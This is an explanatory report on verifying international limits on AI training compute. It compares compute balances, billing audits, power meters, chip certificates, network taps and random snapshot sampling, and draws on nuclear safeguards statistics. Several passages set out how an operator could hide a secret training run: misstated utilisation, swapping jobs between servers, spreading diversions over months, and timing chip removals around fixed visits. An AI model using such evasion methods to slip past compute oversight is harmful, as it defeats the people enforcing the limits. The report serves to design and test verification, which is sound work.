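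Errors would cancel out over many chips if each chip had its own meter and the meters' errors were independent. Even if every meter had a 3% error, the total for 100,000 chips would be accurate to about 0.01%. But if the inspector assumes 40% utilisation and the real figure is 41%, the estimate is too low for every chip, and adding more chips does not reduce the percentage error.

### Choosing a figure for utilisation

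A data centre usually does several kinds of work, each with its own utilisation. If a company spends half its chip-hours on training at 45% utilisation and half on answering users' questions at 15%, the average is 30%. If training takes up 60% of chip-hours the next month, the average rises to 33%, and total computation rises by a tenth although nobody has bought a chip or changed any software. A single figure for the whole site would be wrong by more than the 3% in the example above, so the inspector needs a separate estimate for each kind of work.

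An operator can also benefit from a utilisation figure that is too low. The 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the inspector assumes 40% utilisation and the operator declares 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which at that rate would occupy all the chips all month. If the operator's engineers have secretly reached 50%, the declared work takes only 57.6 million chip-hours. The chips can use the other 14.4 million to do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared work, and the account will still balance.

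To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector assume efficient software and calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. If the chips were active for much longer than that, the operator has to explain why. This protects the inspector, but an honest operator with less efficient software would again seem to have chip-hours missing.

Baker and colleagues propose using the best utilisation achievable in practice, not a theoretical maximum. Inspectors could estimate it from similar jobs on similar clusters, or by modelling the job, although significant uncertainty may remain. They could also help a less efficient operator improve its software, perhaps with compensation. Rival governments may not like giving each other technical help, but Baker and colleagues argue that the gains would be limited because good training software already reaches about 50% utilisation.

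Some honest operators choose not to maximise utilisation. For example, a company that needs to answer users quickly may process fewer requests at once, which lowers utilisation. An inspector would need evidence that the service was fast, such as response times measured from the users' side.

### Billing and allocation records

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes regular "compute provisioning audits" that compare cloud customers' jobs with their bills. The cloud company would calculate each customer's total FLOP itself and, twice a year, send the totals and supporting records to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors. To limit the intrusion, the audits could cover only customers in high-risk countries who use more than a certain number of chip-hours a quarter.

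The records should be good evidence of chip-hours, because customers have a reason to complain if they are billed for too many. They are much weaker evidence of FLOP. Where the cloud company cannot measure utilisation, the paper suggests a default figure or an estimate from power use, but it gives no error rate for the results. A default figure brings back the problem of the inefficient honest operator. The same percentage error also covers about six times as much computation over six months as over 30 days.

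For small customers, however, the inspector may not need to know utilisation. No chip can run faster than its peak rate, so chip-hours multiplied by the peak rate give an upper limit on compute. Even at 100% utilisation, a customer who rents 300 H100s for 30 days can do only about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below MIRI's limit. The inspector can clear that customer using only the bill and the chip's peak rate, and spend the time on larger customers.

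This works only if the inspector sees all the customer's bills. Someone who rents 300 chips from each of five companies would look harmless to each one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore proposes that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. It rates the audits as a "novel" method of medium effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated actor could get around them. These ratings are the authors' judgement and do not come from tests.

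The method is also less useful for a company that trains models on its own chips, because it doesn't bill itself for using them. Its software for assigning jobs to chips will keep logs, but no customer checks them, and the company may be able to falsify them.

### Power meters and other sensors

Computation uses electricity, and an inspector can measure electricity without seeing the operator's code or data. To estimate FLOP, the inspector multiplies the energy the chips used by the number of operations they do per joule.

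Suppose the 100,000 chips draw an average of 500 watts each, or 50 megawatts together (these figures are invented). In 30 days they use about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ joules. If they do 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, the total is again 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But if they actually do 10% more per joule, the inspector will miss about 10²⁵ FLOP, however accurate the meter is.

Efficiency is hard to establish because it depends on what the chips are doing. Simpler arithmetic takes less energy, and fetching data from memory takes energy without adding any operations. Running a chip faster raises its power use by more than its output. The weather also has an effect, and Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day while training Llama 3. An inspector might be able to model all this accurately for a known job, but the same power reading could correspond to different numbers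 of operations depending on whether the chips were training a model or answering users.

An operator could hide work because the same server readings can fit different jobs. Baker and colleagues give an example with simplified numbers, in which one server could have done either 100 FLOP of job A or 200 of job B, and another could have done either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 FLOP of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually does 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. The readings fit the declaration, but half of the work is secret. To prevent this, they propose requiring declarations in which each job runs on roughly the server that does it best.

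Chips also repeat some calculations during training. They often discard an intermediate result and calculate it again later, because fetching it from memory would take longer. A power meter picks up both calculations, but the usual way of counting a model's training compute includes only one, so even an honest developer's account would leave some computation unexplained. The inspector could allow a fixed amount of repetition or forbid it altogether, though a full ban would make training considerably less efficient. Power readings are easier to interpret when a finished model is answering users, because chips do not normally repeat calculations in this way then.

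Baker and colleagues also describe a way to use sensors without estimating FLOP. The inspector would record how power use, or the flow of data in and out of the chips, changes over time, and compare this pattern with the one expected from the declared job. The inspector could get the expected pattern by running the job on a trusted cluster. Chip-hours that match it would count as explained. It is uncertain whether an operator could run the declared job in fewer chip-hours while imitating the pattern, and the paper recommends testing this.

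A few standard power meters can cover a whole data centre, but their readings include the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors, which the inspector has to subtract. Meters on individual chips avoid this, but installing them may mean altering thousands of servers. In either case, inspectors have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed both the sensors and the modelling of workloads among the open research problems.

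### Measurements signed by the chip

Baker and colleagues propose that trusted software on the chips produce a certificate for each job, recording how many chip-hours it took. The chip would sign the certificate with a cryptographic key so that the inspector could tell if anyone had altered it. Chips could also keep a count of the certificates they had issued, so that the inspector could tell if an operator had deleted one.

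This would remove utilisation from the balance. If 100,000 chips ran for 30 days, the certificates should add up to 72 million chip-hours, however efficient the software was. If they add up to 65 million, the operator has to explain the other seven million. The inspector still needs to know how long the chips were switched on and whether the operator ran them faster than declared, since a chip running faster does more operations in an hour.

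Baker and colleagues think that methods built into the chip could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any they considered. A limited version of the certificates these methods would produce already exists as open-source software. The weak point of these methods is security, because the operator has the chip in its building and has time to attack it. The paper cites a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. It also cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in similar security technologies from Intel and AMD. Security flaws in existing AI chips may also be impossible to fix, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

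### Network records

A large undeclared job should produce traffic between chips that the declared jobs do not explain. Inspectors could record this traffic with network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. The taps would not measure FLOP, but they could provide evidence about which jobs used the chips.

According to Baker and colleagues, the data passing through a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so taps would have to record random samples or process the data as it arrived. Links between servers are easier to tap but reveal less than links between individual chips, which are faster and often use proprietary technology. Establishing from the recorded data that a cluster ran only the declared code is "an unsolved problem", according to the paper.

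*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting taps at the boundary of the data centre instead. Each tap would send the inspector only hashes of the traffic, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the data. Later, the inspector would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

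According to the paper, if the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, however many records there are. But the share of records that are misreported can differ from the share of computation they cover. If the operator needed to misreport only one record in 100,000 to get its results out, 3,200 challenges would have about a 3% chance of finding one. The taps are meant to stop results from leaving the building unnoticed, and do not stop anyone from training a model inside it. The device exists only as a design, though the paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

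One reason to collect such detailed evidence is that total FLOP may be the wrong thing to measure. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya expects that neither a model's total training FLOP nor the split between training and use would be enough to prevent covert development. This is a good reason to look beyond the total if a treaty allows only approved models or forbids certain uses, because inspectors could learn little about compliance from a correct total. Inspectors still need the total to enforce a limit on the size of training runs, or to find out whether a cluster had time for an extra job.

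More detailed evidence does not eliminate false alarms. Cankaya points out that inspectors cannot tell from a failed hash match alone whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. If operators can always blame a malfunction, the system will not deter them, and if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will collapse. The paper recommends testing the system to learn which faults are common, and agreeing beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

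### Sampling chips for traces of a model

Shavit's proposal avoids the subtraction. Inspectors would look for a piece of the forbidden model on one of the chips rather than estimate how much computation the chips did.

The method depends on the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. At random moments, the firmware pauses the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory, and computes a hash of the copy. The chip keeps the hash or sends it to a server the inspector trusts, and the operator stores the copy. The timing has to be random so that the operator can't swap in weights that reveal no violation just before each copy is made.

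When inspectors examine the chip, the operator must produce the weights that match the hash, along with the records of the training run they came from. Two training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same weights, so a single snapshot can identify the run. If the run broke the rules, or the operator cannot explain the snapshot, the inspector has found a violation. Inefficient software can trigger an alarm in a compute balance but not in this check.

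Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to check. Its symbols are:

- H: the size of the training run to be caught, in FLOP
- a: the FLOP one chip can do in a day at its maximum rate
- T: the length of the run in days
- C: the number of chips the operator has
- f: the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- Tₘ: the number of days in each round of inspections
- p: the detection probability the inspector wants
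- s: the number of chips to check in each round

One chip does aT FLOP during the run, so the operator needs at least H/(aT) chips. A randomly picked chip is one of these with probability H/(aTC).

The chip also has to have saved a snapshot. If snapshots come at random at an average rate of f a day, the chance that a chip saves none in Tₘ days is e^(−fTₘ), and the chance that it saves at least one is 1 − e^(−fTₘ). Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance q that a single check finds evidence:

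q = (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))

All s checks in a round fail with probability (1 − q)^s. There are T/Tₘ rounds during the run, so the chance that the operator escapes every time is (1 − q)^(sT/Tₘ). The inspector wants this to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and solving for s gives Shavit's Equation 1:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (Tₘ/T)

For example, suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s does a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 365 days. Each chip can do 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run needs about 314 chips, or 0.314% of the stock. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average and rounds last 30 days, about 95% of those chips will have at least one snapshot per round, so q is about 0.298%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the run over the year, the inspector needs about 771 checks, or about 63 per round.

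The same calculation for other sizes of run, again for 100,000 chips, gives these results in Shavit's paper:

| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for a one-year run | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 |
| PaLM, a Google language model | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 |
| Projected model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 |
| Larger projected model | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 |

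More frequent snapshots would not save many checks, because nearly every chip in the run already has a snapshot. Doubling the rate would reduce the number of checks from 771 to about 734, while reducing the rate to one a month would raise it to about 1,160. Each snapshot briefly stops a chip, and the rest of the cluster may have to wait for it, so the operator has a reason to want as few snapshots as possible.

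### What the 90% means

The 90% is the chance of catching a year-long run at some point during the year, though the mention of 30 days in the caption of Shavit's table might suggest it is the chance each month. The figure of 771 is for a 365-day run with 30-day rounds. If both were 30 days, the formula would give about 758. With 63 checks in a round, the chance of catching the 314-chip run in any one round is only about 17%, and the cumulative chance takes nearly four months to reach 50%.

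A faster run is easier to catch in a single round. To finish in 30 days, the operator would need about 3,800 chips, and the same 63 checks would have about a 90% chance of finding one with a snapshot. According to Shavit's appendices, an operator would gain little by changing the length of the run. Using fewer chips for longer makes each check less likely to succeed but gives the inspector more rounds, so even if the run took 100 times as long, the detection probability would fall by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time does not help the operator either, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

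A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped in time. Shavit therefore promises a 90% chance of detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, and counts only the snapshots from the second half. The slow run on 314 chips would train for a year before reaching the limit, and inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching it during the following year. An inspector who wants to catch the run before it passes the limit can set H at half the limit, which roughly doubles the number of checks to 1,540 a year.

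Even so, sampling is much more likely than the compute balance to detect a slow run. The 314 chips do about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days, or 0.8% of the computation in the earlier example. With a 3% standard error, the balance would raise an alarm about 8% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no secret run. Sampling has a 17% chance of finding one of the chips in the same month. That chance would be higher in practice, because Shavit assumes that the secret run uses its chips at 100% utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the operator would need about 785 chips, and the chance of finding one in a single round would rise to 38%.

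### What sampling requires

These results depend on firmware that the operator cannot switch off or replace. Chipmakers can make chips that run only authorised firmware, and Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips. But many older AI chips lack the necessary security features. The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of the memory.

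Data-centre chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to tell such work apart from AI training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from taking snapshots. The 90% would then apply only to the chips the operator lets the inspector monitor, and a secret training run on exempt chips would leave no snapshots to inspect.

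Shavit's estimate that the whole world would need about 232 inspectors depends on the same conditions. It covers 10 million chips, more than five times the world's stock in 2022. Its 90% figure is again the chance of catching the run over a full year.

The number of checks needed rises roughly in proportion to the world's total computing capacity, whether that grows through more chips or faster ones, and falls in proportion to the size of the run. Under Shavit's assumptions, enforcing MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2.3 million checks a year and 2,300 inspectors. Catching runs before they passed the limit would take about twice that.

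The assumed 1,000 checks per inspector per year come to about four per working day, which Shavit thinks is realistic, especially if operators bring the chips to a central location. If inspectors managed only two a day, the original estimate would rise to 464 inspectors.

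## Does more frequent accounting detect more?

More frequent accounting detects sudden diversions more reliably and sooner. It helps much less with slow ones, and can make them easier to miss if the inspector judges each period separately. The right accounting period therefore depends on whether the inspector mainly wants to find out that a diversion happened or to find out before it has served its purpose.

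### Detection and timely detection

Nuclear inspectors have separate goals for detecting abrupt and protracted diversion. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls a diversion abrupt if a state takes a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in a single action, and protracted if it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium.

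The inspection goal for a facility has two parts, quantity and timeliness. To meet the quantity part, inspectors must be able to conclude from the balance at the end of the accounting period that nobody diverted a significant quantity over the whole period. To meet the timeliness part, they need interim inspections that would reveal an abrupt diversion.

How often to make interim checks depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The conversion times below are from the IAEA's glossary, and the target detection times are from an earlier edition, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005).

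| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Target detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused compounds of the same materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These targets set the timing of inspections. A store of separated plutonium needs a check about once a month, spent fuel about every three months, and low-enriched uranium once a year. The agency may accept longer intervals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material. According to Cochran, inspections happen less often than the targets require because the agency is short of resources and member states resist.

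Cochran also thinks the targets are too long. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished bomb parts two or three weeks before the next one. Cochran considers the conversion time realistic and estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even detection within a week or so would leave too little time for diplomacy, or for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council.

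For AI chips, the natural counterpart of the conversion time is the time needed to train a forbidden model. This assumes that the violation has served its purpose once the model is finished. That seems reasonable because, as Shavit notes, anyone who has the weights can copy them undetectably. An inspector who finds the training run a month later can get the operator punished, and the prospect of punishment may deter others, but the model will still exist.

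### Twelve monthly tests or one annual test

The data centre in the earlier example has 100,000 chips and does about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. The inspector's estimate of that total has a standard error of 3%, or 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the inspector draws up a balance for each of twelve 30-day months, and the errors are normally distributed and independent from month to month. As before, these assumptions are illustrative.

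The inspector could test each month separately. But with a 5% false-alarm probability each month, an honest operator would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. To keep the annual figure at 5%, the inspector has to set the monthly one at

1 − 0.95^(1/12) ≈ 0.43%

This puts the monthly threshold 2.63 standard errors above zero, at about 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The inspector could instead add up the twelve monthly balances and test only the total. Because independent errors partly cancel, the standard error of the total is only √12 times the monthly one, or 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero is then about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

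Suppose the operator diverts 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one month, the work of about 14,500 chips. This is 4.82 monthly standard errors, which exceeds the monthly threshold by 2.19 standard errors, so the monthly test has about a 99% chance of detecting it. In the annual total, the same diversion is only 1.39 standard errors, which is below the annual threshold, so the annual test has about a 40% chance of detecting it.

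If the operator instead diverts 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP evenly over the year, using about 2,800 chips, each month's share is only 0.94 monthly standard errors. The chance of an alarm in any one month is 4.5%, and the chance of at least one alarm during the year is

1 − (1 − 0.045)¹² ≈ 43%

In the annual total, the diversion is 3.25 standard errors, and the test detects it about 95% of the time.

| Diversion | Twelve monthly tests | One annual test |
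|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one month | 99% | 40% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP spread over the year | 14% | 40% |
| 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP spread over the year | 43% | 95% |

The middle row matters most if the operator knows how the inspector works. By spreading the smaller diversion over the year, the operator can reduce the monthly tests' probability of detecting it from 99% to 14%. Spreading it out doesn't affect the annual test, because the year's total stays the same.

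### A theorem about subdividing the balance

In the 1970s, nuclear accountants asked whether they could detect more by closing the books more often. Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech published an answer in 1981, which *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) restates. If the operator can split a diversion across periods in whatever way is hardest to detect, the inspector's best test is to add up the balances from all periods and test the total. Testing the periods separately can only lower the detection probability that the inspector can guarantee.

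That guaranteed probability is

Φ(M/σ − z)

where M is the total amount diverted, σ is the standard error of the summed balances, and z is the threshold in standard errors (1.645 for 5% false alarms). Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. With the annual figures above, the formula gives 40% for a diversion of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 95% for one of 3.5 × 10²⁵.

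The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The errors are normally distributed, and the inspector knows their size and how they are correlated.
- The number of periods and the total diverted are fixed.
- The false-alarm limit applies to the whole stretch of time, not to each period.
- The operator chooses the pattern that is hardest to detect.
- The inspector cares only whether the diversion comes to light by the end, not how soon.
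- The records are genuine.

The last two conditions are the most restrictive for AI, because a regulator who wants to stop a training run cares how soon the alarm comes, and an operator with something to hide may falsify its records. Avenhaus and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also describe a conflict between a high detection probability, which favours a late test, and a short detection time, which favours early tests.

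The theorem is also about how to test data, not how often to collect it. An inspector can ask for monthly reports, add them up and still test the annual total. Monthly reports are also useful because engineers can still remember why a job ran slowly, logs are less likely to have been deleted, and the monthly figures help show where to look if the annual total triggers an alarm.

Monthly accounting may also make the annual compute total more accurate. If the inspector estimates utilisation once and applies the figure to the whole year, a 3% error in that estimate produces a 3% error in the total. With twelve monthly estimates, each with an independent error of about 3%, the error in the total falls to about 0.9%.

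### Errors that repeat

Independence is the weakest assumption in the example. If the inspector overlooks an efficient piece of software in January, the same software will probably still be running in February.

If the whole 3% error repeats every month, the errors add up instead of partly cancelling, and the standard error of the annual total is twelve times the monthly one, or 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The annual test's chance of detecting the evenly spread diversion of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP then falls from 95% to 24%. For the test to have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion, the diversion would have to be about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than all the computation the data centre does in a month.

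Detection falls sharply even when only part of the error repeats. If the 3% is made up of a 2% error that repeats and a 2.2% error that varies independently, the annual test detects the same diversion only 38% of the time.

The model plant that Avenhaus and colleagues studied has the same problem. It separates plutonium from 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year and closes its books every five working days. The standard error of one balance is 4 kg. If these errors were independent, the standard error over 60 balances would be about 31 kg, but the report gives 154 kg. Nearly all of this comes from instruments that measure the plutonium entering the plant and are not recalibrated between periods. Without errors of that kind, the total would be only about 6 kg, because each intermediate stock count closes one balance and opens the next, so its error cancels.

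Recalibrating the instruments would have helped that plant detect a steady loss, while more frequent balances would have helped little. The equivalent for a data centre is to establish utilisation afresh in each period, preferably by a method that does not repeat the previous period's errors.

Repeating errors are less of a problem for detecting sudden diversions. If the inspector overestimates every month by the same 3%, comparing March with the other months removes the error, and an extra 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March stands out. But a real change in the data centre's workload that month would stand out too, so the inspector would still have to find out what changed.

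Some errors cancel from one month to the next. If a job runs past midnight on 31 March and the operator counts all of it in April, March will show compute unaccounted for and April will show an equal surplus. An inspector who looks only at March could raise a false alarm, even though the error doesn't change the annual total.

### Running totals

In the 1970s and 1980s, nuclear researchers developed "near-real-time accountancy", in which a plant draws up a balance every few days. They then needed tests that could use each new balance as it arrived and still detect slow losses. *Sequential Tests for Near-Real-Time Accounting* (Cobb, 1981) recommended sequential tests, which either raise an alarm or wait for more data after each balance.

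The simplest version keeps a running total of everything unaccounted for since the start and compares it with a threshold at the end of each period. The inspector can raise an alarm after any period but clears the operator only at the end of the year. In the steady compute diversion above, with independent errors, the running total is 0.9 standard errors after one month, 1.9 after four, 2.8 after nine and 3.2 after twelve. A large diversion may therefore trigger an alarm before the year ends.

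Testing early can make a loss harder to detect, because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm and the thresholds must be higher to compensate. The effect can be small. In an example with two periods, Avenhaus and colleagues found that testing the running total after each period had about a 94% chance of detecting a loss split evenly between them, compared with 95% for a single test at the end.

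Another version, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is the cumulative sum or CUSUM test. Applied to compute, it would work like this:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + this month's unaccounted-for compute − an allowance)

The inspector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score cannot fall below zero, so a surplus in the spring does not offset a diversion that begins in the autumn. Because the test can run indefinitely, its designers usually don't set a false-alarm probability. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* explains that they instead try to detect a real change quickly while keeping the average time to a false alarm long.

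Both tests can use either raw or corrected balances. To correct a balance, the inspector subtracts the amount expected from earlier balances, which removes much of the repeating error. For example, if a plant has come up 2 kg short every week, the correction removes much of that shortfall, so departures from the usual pattern are easier to see.

Avenhaus and colleagues compared several tests on the 60 balances of their model plant, with a total false-alarm probability of 5%. Their results, with one figure from the formula above for the whole-period balance in the last column, include these detection probabilities:

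| Test | 50 kg lost over all 60 periods | 500 kg lost over all 60 periods | 50 kg lost over periods 11–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One balance for all 60 periods | 9% | 95% | 9% |
| Running total, raw balances | 9% | 90% | 7% |
| CUSUM, raw balances | 9% | 94% | 9% |
| CUSUM, corrected balances | 5% | 26% | 96% |

The corrected CUSUM almost always detects a 50 kg loss that begins in period 11. But if the loss begins in the first period and never stops, the test usually misses even 500 kg, because it has no loss-free periods for comparison. When a 50 kg loss ran from period 1 to period 40, the test gave almost no sign of it until the loss stopped. Avenhaus and colleagues conclude that no test is best against every pattern of loss.

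The same thing could happen with compute. If an operator diverts a tenth of its chips starting in the first month of inspections, its records will look like those of an honest operator with lower utilisation. Comparing each month with the previous ones won't reveal the diversion. Inspectors could detect it only with an estimate of utilisation from outside the account.

An inspector who wants to catch both sudden and slow diversions can combine tests, but has to divide the false-alarm probability between them. Avenhaus and colleagues warn against using every available test, because that would produce too many false alarms. In the compute example with independent errors, the inspector could allow a false-alarm probability of 2.5% a year for the monthly tests and 2.5% for the annual one. The combination would detect the one-month diversion at least 97% of the time and the evenly spread one at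 least 90% of the time, a loss of only a few percentage points on each.

### How long missing chips go unnoticed

Chip accounts avoid most of these difficulties because a chip is either there or not. If an operator removes ten chips a month starting in January, all hundred are still missing at the end of October, and an inspector who checks a sample of the listed chips then could discover any of these removals.

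But the inspector can still lose track of small, repeated losses. Suppose the inspector accepts a shortfall of ten chips in January as a clerical error and corrects the books. The February account then starts from the lower number, so it is short only by the next ten. After a year of this, 120 chips are gone, though no single account was short by more than ten. The inspector should therefore keep a running total of everything written off, as in the nuclear tests.

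For chips, the main benefit of more frequent visits is a shorter delay. Suppose an inspector visits every t days, and each visit has a probability p of finding missing chips that stay missing. Let N be the average number of visits this takes. The inspector always makes one visit, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start, so

N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p

If the operator removes the chips just after a visit, the average delay is t/p. If the chips disappear at a random time between visits, the first visit comes t/2 days later on average, and the remaining 1/p − 1 visits take t days each. The average delay is then

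t/2 + t(1/p − 1) = t(1/p − 1/2)

For example, if each monthly visit has a 50% chance of detecting a removal, detection takes an average of 60 days if the operator times the removal well, and 45 days if it does not.

Visiting more often does not have to mean checking more chips. Consider again an operator with 100,000 chips, 100 of which are missing. The inspector can make about 2,950 checks every 90 days, or divide them among shorter intervals:

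| Visits every | Checks per visit | Chance of success per visit | Average delay, removal just after a visit | Average delay, removal at a random time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2,950 | 95% | 95 days | 50 days |
| 30 days | 983 | 63% | 48 days | 33 days |
| 7 days | 229 | 21% | 34 days | 31 days |

Splitting the same number of checks across three monthly visits gives the inspector the same 95% chance of finding a missing chip within 90 days as one quarterly visit, but losses are detected sooner. Most of the benefit comes from moving to monthly visits. Splitting the checks further still leaves an average delay of about 30 days, and travel costs keep rising.

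### Fixed and random visit dates

The calculation assumes that missing chips stay missing. If the operator knows the date of the next visit, it can bring them back in time, and p falls to zero. Even a violation that the operator cannot hide goes unnoticed if it starts after one visit and ends before the next.

Visits on random dates remove that safe interval, because the operator never knows it has time to finish before the next one. Suppose the inspector visits without notice, and each day has the same 1-in-t chance of a visit regardless of when the last one was. The average wait for the next visit is then t days whenever the operator starts, and the average delay is t/p. Fixed visits have the same average delay if the operator starts just after one, and a shorter average delay if the chips disappear at a random time.

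Suppose an operator removes some chips for ten days, and any visit during that time has a 95% chance of discovering this. If visits happen exactly every 30 days, an operator who plans carefully will never be caught. If visits happen at random times but at the same average rate, the operator has about a 27% chance of being caught each time it removes chips for ten days.

Random visits sometimes come too late, however. Suppose an operator has moved 10,000 of its 100,000 chips to a secret site for 29 days. A visit with 30 random checks has a 96% chance of finding at least one of them missing. If the operator can't bring the chips back for inspections, fixed visits every 14 days will almost certainly discover the removal within the 29 days. Random visits that average one every 14 days will discover it about 86% of the time, because sometimes no visit falls within that period. If the operator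 can bring the chips back before each scheduled visit, fixed visits will find nothing missing, but random visits will still discover the removal about 86% of the time.

Choosing one random day in each fortnight would limit the longest wait between inspections, but if the inspector comes on the first day, the operator knows that nobody will return for at least 13 days. An occasional second visit in the same fortnight would make it riskier for the operator to rely on that gap.

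### Shorter rounds of snapshot checks

Inspectors looking for missing chips will find none missing if the chips are back in their racks before the visit. In Shavit's scheme, model snapshots stay in a chip's log, so inspectors can find them after a training run has finished. With these logs, detecting past violations depends less on when inspectors visit.

The number of checks in Shavit's formula still depends on the length of an inspection round. The formula gives these results for a 90% chance of detecting the earlier example, a year-long run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP hidden among 100,000 H100s.

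| Length of a round | Chance that a chip in the run saves a snapshot during the round | Checks per round | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | nearly 100% | 181 | 732 |
| 30 days | 95% | 63 | 771 |
| 7 days | 50% | 28 | 1,460 |
| 1 day | 10% | 21 | 7,700 |

Shorter rounds require fewer checks per round but more in total. After a week, about half the chips in the secret run have not yet saved a snapshot, so checking one of them finds nothing.

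This overstates the number of checks needed, because the formula treats every round as if the run had just begun. Shavit points out that chips are more likely to hold a snapshot in later rounds. If snapshots from earlier rounds stay in the log, practically every chip in the run will have one after the first month or so. Weekly or daily rounds would then need only about 750 checks a year. An inspector can therefore shorten the rounds without much extra checking, as long as the operator can't delete old entries.

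In return, the inspector learns of a violation sooner. Shavit aims to catch a run within one round of its end, and calculates that the run's timing relative to inspections could delay this by at most one more round. Detection could therefore come as late as two months after the model is finished with 30-day rounds, but only two weeks after with weekly rounds.

### Choosing the accounting period

To stop a training run, the inspector has to find it while it is still going on and leave enough time for someone to act. At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does 4 × 10¹⁴. So 10,000 of them do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second together, and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in

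10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The same chips need about 289 days for 10²⁶ FLOP. For other numbers of chips, the times are:

| Chips used | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and the operator could divert at most 10,000 chips, quarterly visits are probably enough. Inspectors who find the chips missing on day 90 would have more than six months to respond. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a monthly visit could come the day after the model is finished, so inspectors would need to visit at least every two weeks.

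Filing deadlines add to the delay. If AI regulators adopted the nuclear deadline for reporting changes, which is 30 days after the end of the month, an inspector might not learn of a change on 1 March until the end of April. A 29-day training run that started that day would have finished a month earlier. The proposed twice-yearly audits of cloud companies could find such a run only after it had ended. Timely detection requires a shorter filing deadline as well as a shorter accounting period.

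Even weekly visits are too slow for the largest operators. An operator that used all of its 100,000 chips could do 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. Stopping this would require continuous reporting, such as signed records from the chips, or a rule that large jobs need approval before they start. Periodic accounts would still provide evidence afterward.

Shorter periods also help a compute balance detect smaller sudden diversions. In the example with a 3% error and 5% false alarms a year, these are the smallest diversions that the inspector would detect 95% of the time, if each falls within a single period:

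| Accounting period | Smallest reliably detected diversion |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 7 days | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The weekly figure is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the inspector can estimate a single week's compute to within 3%, although workloads vary more from week to week than from month to month. It also assumes that each week's error is independent, although most of the software stays the same, so some errors could recur. The inspector would still need to test the running total, because an operator could spread a diversion over several weeks.

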